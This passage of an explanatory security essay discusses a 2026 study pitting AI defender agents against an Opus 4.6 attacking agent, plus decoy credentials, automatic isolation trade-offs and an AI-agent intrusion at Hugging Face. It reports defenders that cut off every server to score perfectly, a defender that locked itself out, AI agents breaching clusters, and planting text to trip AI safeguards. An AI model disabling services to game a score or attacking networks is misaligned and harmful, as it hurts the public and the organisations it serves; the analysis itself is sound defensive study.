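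Gary Barlet of Illumio, which sells segmentation products, told MeriTalk that organisations should worry less about preventing every breach and more about limiting the damage. That is reasonable general advice, but barriers between machines would not have protected files on the machine with the flaw. The centre could have reduced the damage by deleting shared files after a few days, leaving only recent ones for an intruder to find. Encryption would have helped only if the file-sharing system could not decrypt the files for an intruder.

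Earlier detection could also have helped if the intruders took the files gradually. The number of people affected does not indicate whether they did, because a single file may contain the details of thousands.

### AI defenders

An AI agent can read alerts all night and start responding within seconds. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps by putting AI defenders on practice networks while an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 attacked. The defenders used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own machines.

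The researchers first used two networks from MHBench and gave the attacker an hour to collect "flags", pieces of data planted on the machines. The two defending models had almost identical results.

| Defence | Flags taken on a network of 6 machines | Flags taken on a network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
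| One agent with control of every machine | 0 | 0 |

An agent that protected only one web server on the smaller network helped little because the attacker used an identical flaw in the server beside it. A single agent with control of every machine stopped the attacker completely, at a cost of $1.31 to $6.41 per session.

However, the defenders on the larger network got their perfect score by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. An agency that did this would shut down its own services. The score was based only on the attacker's flags, so the outage did not lower it.

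The second set of tests used two more realistic networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. One imitated a technology company, and the other a healthcare provider linked to a government agency.

| Network | Defender | Machines the attacker took over | Length of attack | What the defender did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 | 4 h 11 min | – |
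| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min | Detected the attacker after about 2 hours but never contained it |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 | 4 h 45 min | Detected the attacker after about 20 minutes but never contained it |
| Healthcare and government | None | 16 | About 48 h in several sessions | – |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min | Detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it after 48 |
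| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min | Never detected the attacker |

On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender changed all the domain's passwords but left default passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to those tools and found an administrator's new password in a record of the defender's commands. The defender had nearly tripled the time the attacker needed, but failed to use that time to contain the attacker. In a 2025 advisory on lessons from a real intrusion, CISA recommended that organisations collect their logs centrally, outside the normal network. Those logs also need their own strong credentials.

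The smaller model detected the attacker much sooner, but this helped little because the model responded badly. It changed no passwords, and four hours in it locked itself out of its own machine by disabling password logins before setting up another way to log in.

The results on the healthcare and government network are weaker evidence for AI defenders than they appear. The attacker made no progress even when the smaller model failed to notice it, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. The attacker also had far less time in the defended runs, and even without a defender it took over only three machines in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. Opus 4.6 contained the attacker within 48 minutes, but the comparison cannot show how many machines this kept from being taken over.

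Several other conditions favoured the defenders. They had administrator credentials and full plans of the realistic networks, and 30 minutes to prepare there. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge probably made detection look easier than it is. Some of the researchers work for CYBER RANGES and others for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini.

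Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect better models to help attackers and defenders equally. That may be too optimistic, because an attacker needs only one working route, while a defender has to close many and keep the services running. Stronger models might still balance security and service better than Opus 4.6 did. A useful next test would simulate members of the public using the services and deduct points whenever the defender blocked their access.

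### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a false password or key that administrators leave where an intruder is likely to look. No employee or program needs it, so an attempt to log in with it is a strong sign of an intruder. The agency could leave a file on the old records server with what appears to be an administrator's password. The account would have no rights, and any attempt to use it would alert the SOC and identify the machine it came from.

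Decoys work well against an intruder who tries everything. Suppose an agent finds 10 real credentials and 10 decoys and cannot tell them apart. The chance that its first three choices are all real is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or about 11%, so it has an 89% chance of setting off an alarm within three tries. A patient intruder might first check which accounts people use, so the decoys need a believable history of use.

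Decoy credentials do not detect an intruder who exploits a software flaw and never tries a stolen credential. They can occasionally cause false alarms, for example when a curious employee finds a decoy file and tries the password in it. Whole machines can also serve as decoys, and Amazon used such systems to catch ARTEX agents.

tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face's Incident Report, Context Bombs, AI does Cryptanalysis* mentions a newer idea, which is to plant text that triggers an AI model's safeguards and makes it stop. This would probably do little against a model whose operators have switched off those safeguards, as OpenAI had before the Hugging Face intrusion.

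### When automatic isolation goes wrong

Automatic isolation software cuts a suspicious machine off from everything except the security team's tools. A false alert may stop one employee from working for an afternoon if it isolates a laptop, or leave thousands of people without money if it isolates a server that processes benefit payments.

An agency can compare the two risks. If *p* is the chance that an alert is real, *H* is the harm from letting an intruder continue and *C* is the cost of isolating a machine by mistake, isolation is the better choice on average when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). Suppose an intruder would cause $5 million in harm. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500, isolation is justified even if only one alert in 10,000 is real. If wrongly disconnecting the benefits server costs $1 million, more than one alert in six must be real.

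These amounts are invented, and a missed benefit payment does harm that a dollar figure cannot fully measure. But the calculation supports using different rules for different machines. Software could isolate laptops after any credible alert, while isolating the benefits server might require an attempted login with a decoy credential or a decision by someone on duty.

If automated containment disconnects a server after a few failed logins, an attacker can shut down a public service without breaking into it. Agencies can reduce this risk by limiting how many machines the software may isolate at once and by choosing narrower actions where possible. For example, blocking administrative connections to the benefits server might stop the intruder while payments continue. A person should then review the decision quickly, and the agency needs a tested way to reverse it that does not depend on the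 isolated machine.

Many old systems cannot run detection and isolation software, a gap that IBM's *Insights from CISA’s red team findings and the evolution of EDR* also describes. To isolate the old records server, the agency would have to cut its connection at the gateway or a firewall, and it should find out beforehand which other programs would stop working.

### Was there time to stop the Hugging Face intrusion?

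At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, OpenAI's researchers described a campaign that unfolded over several weeks, according to IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026). Speakers at the session called it a "watershed moment" and urged organisations to invest in autonomous defences, although the case for such defences rests partly on the idea that AI agents move too fast for people to respond.

The security company ESET's publication WeLiveSecurity drew a different lesson from the conference. It argued that the attack had not happened at lightning speed and that the main failure was people's failure to control the agents. That fits OpenAI's decision to let the test continue after an early warning, since a faster alert would not have changed that decision.

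Familiar detection methods might have helped at Hugging Face. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules look for the kinds of behaviour the agents showed. But matching rules to an attack after it has happened is easier than spotting it among thousands of other alerts.

The agents took almost 13 hours to go from their first command on a Hugging Face server to control of the company's clusters. That is slow enough for a SOC that is always on duty to respond. The daily team in the earlier example would have had about an even chance of stopping the agents, if the first command had set off an alert that the team recognised. But the agents ran that command on a Saturday afternoon, so a team that worked only on weekdays would have seen the alert on Monday, more than a day after the agents had taken control.
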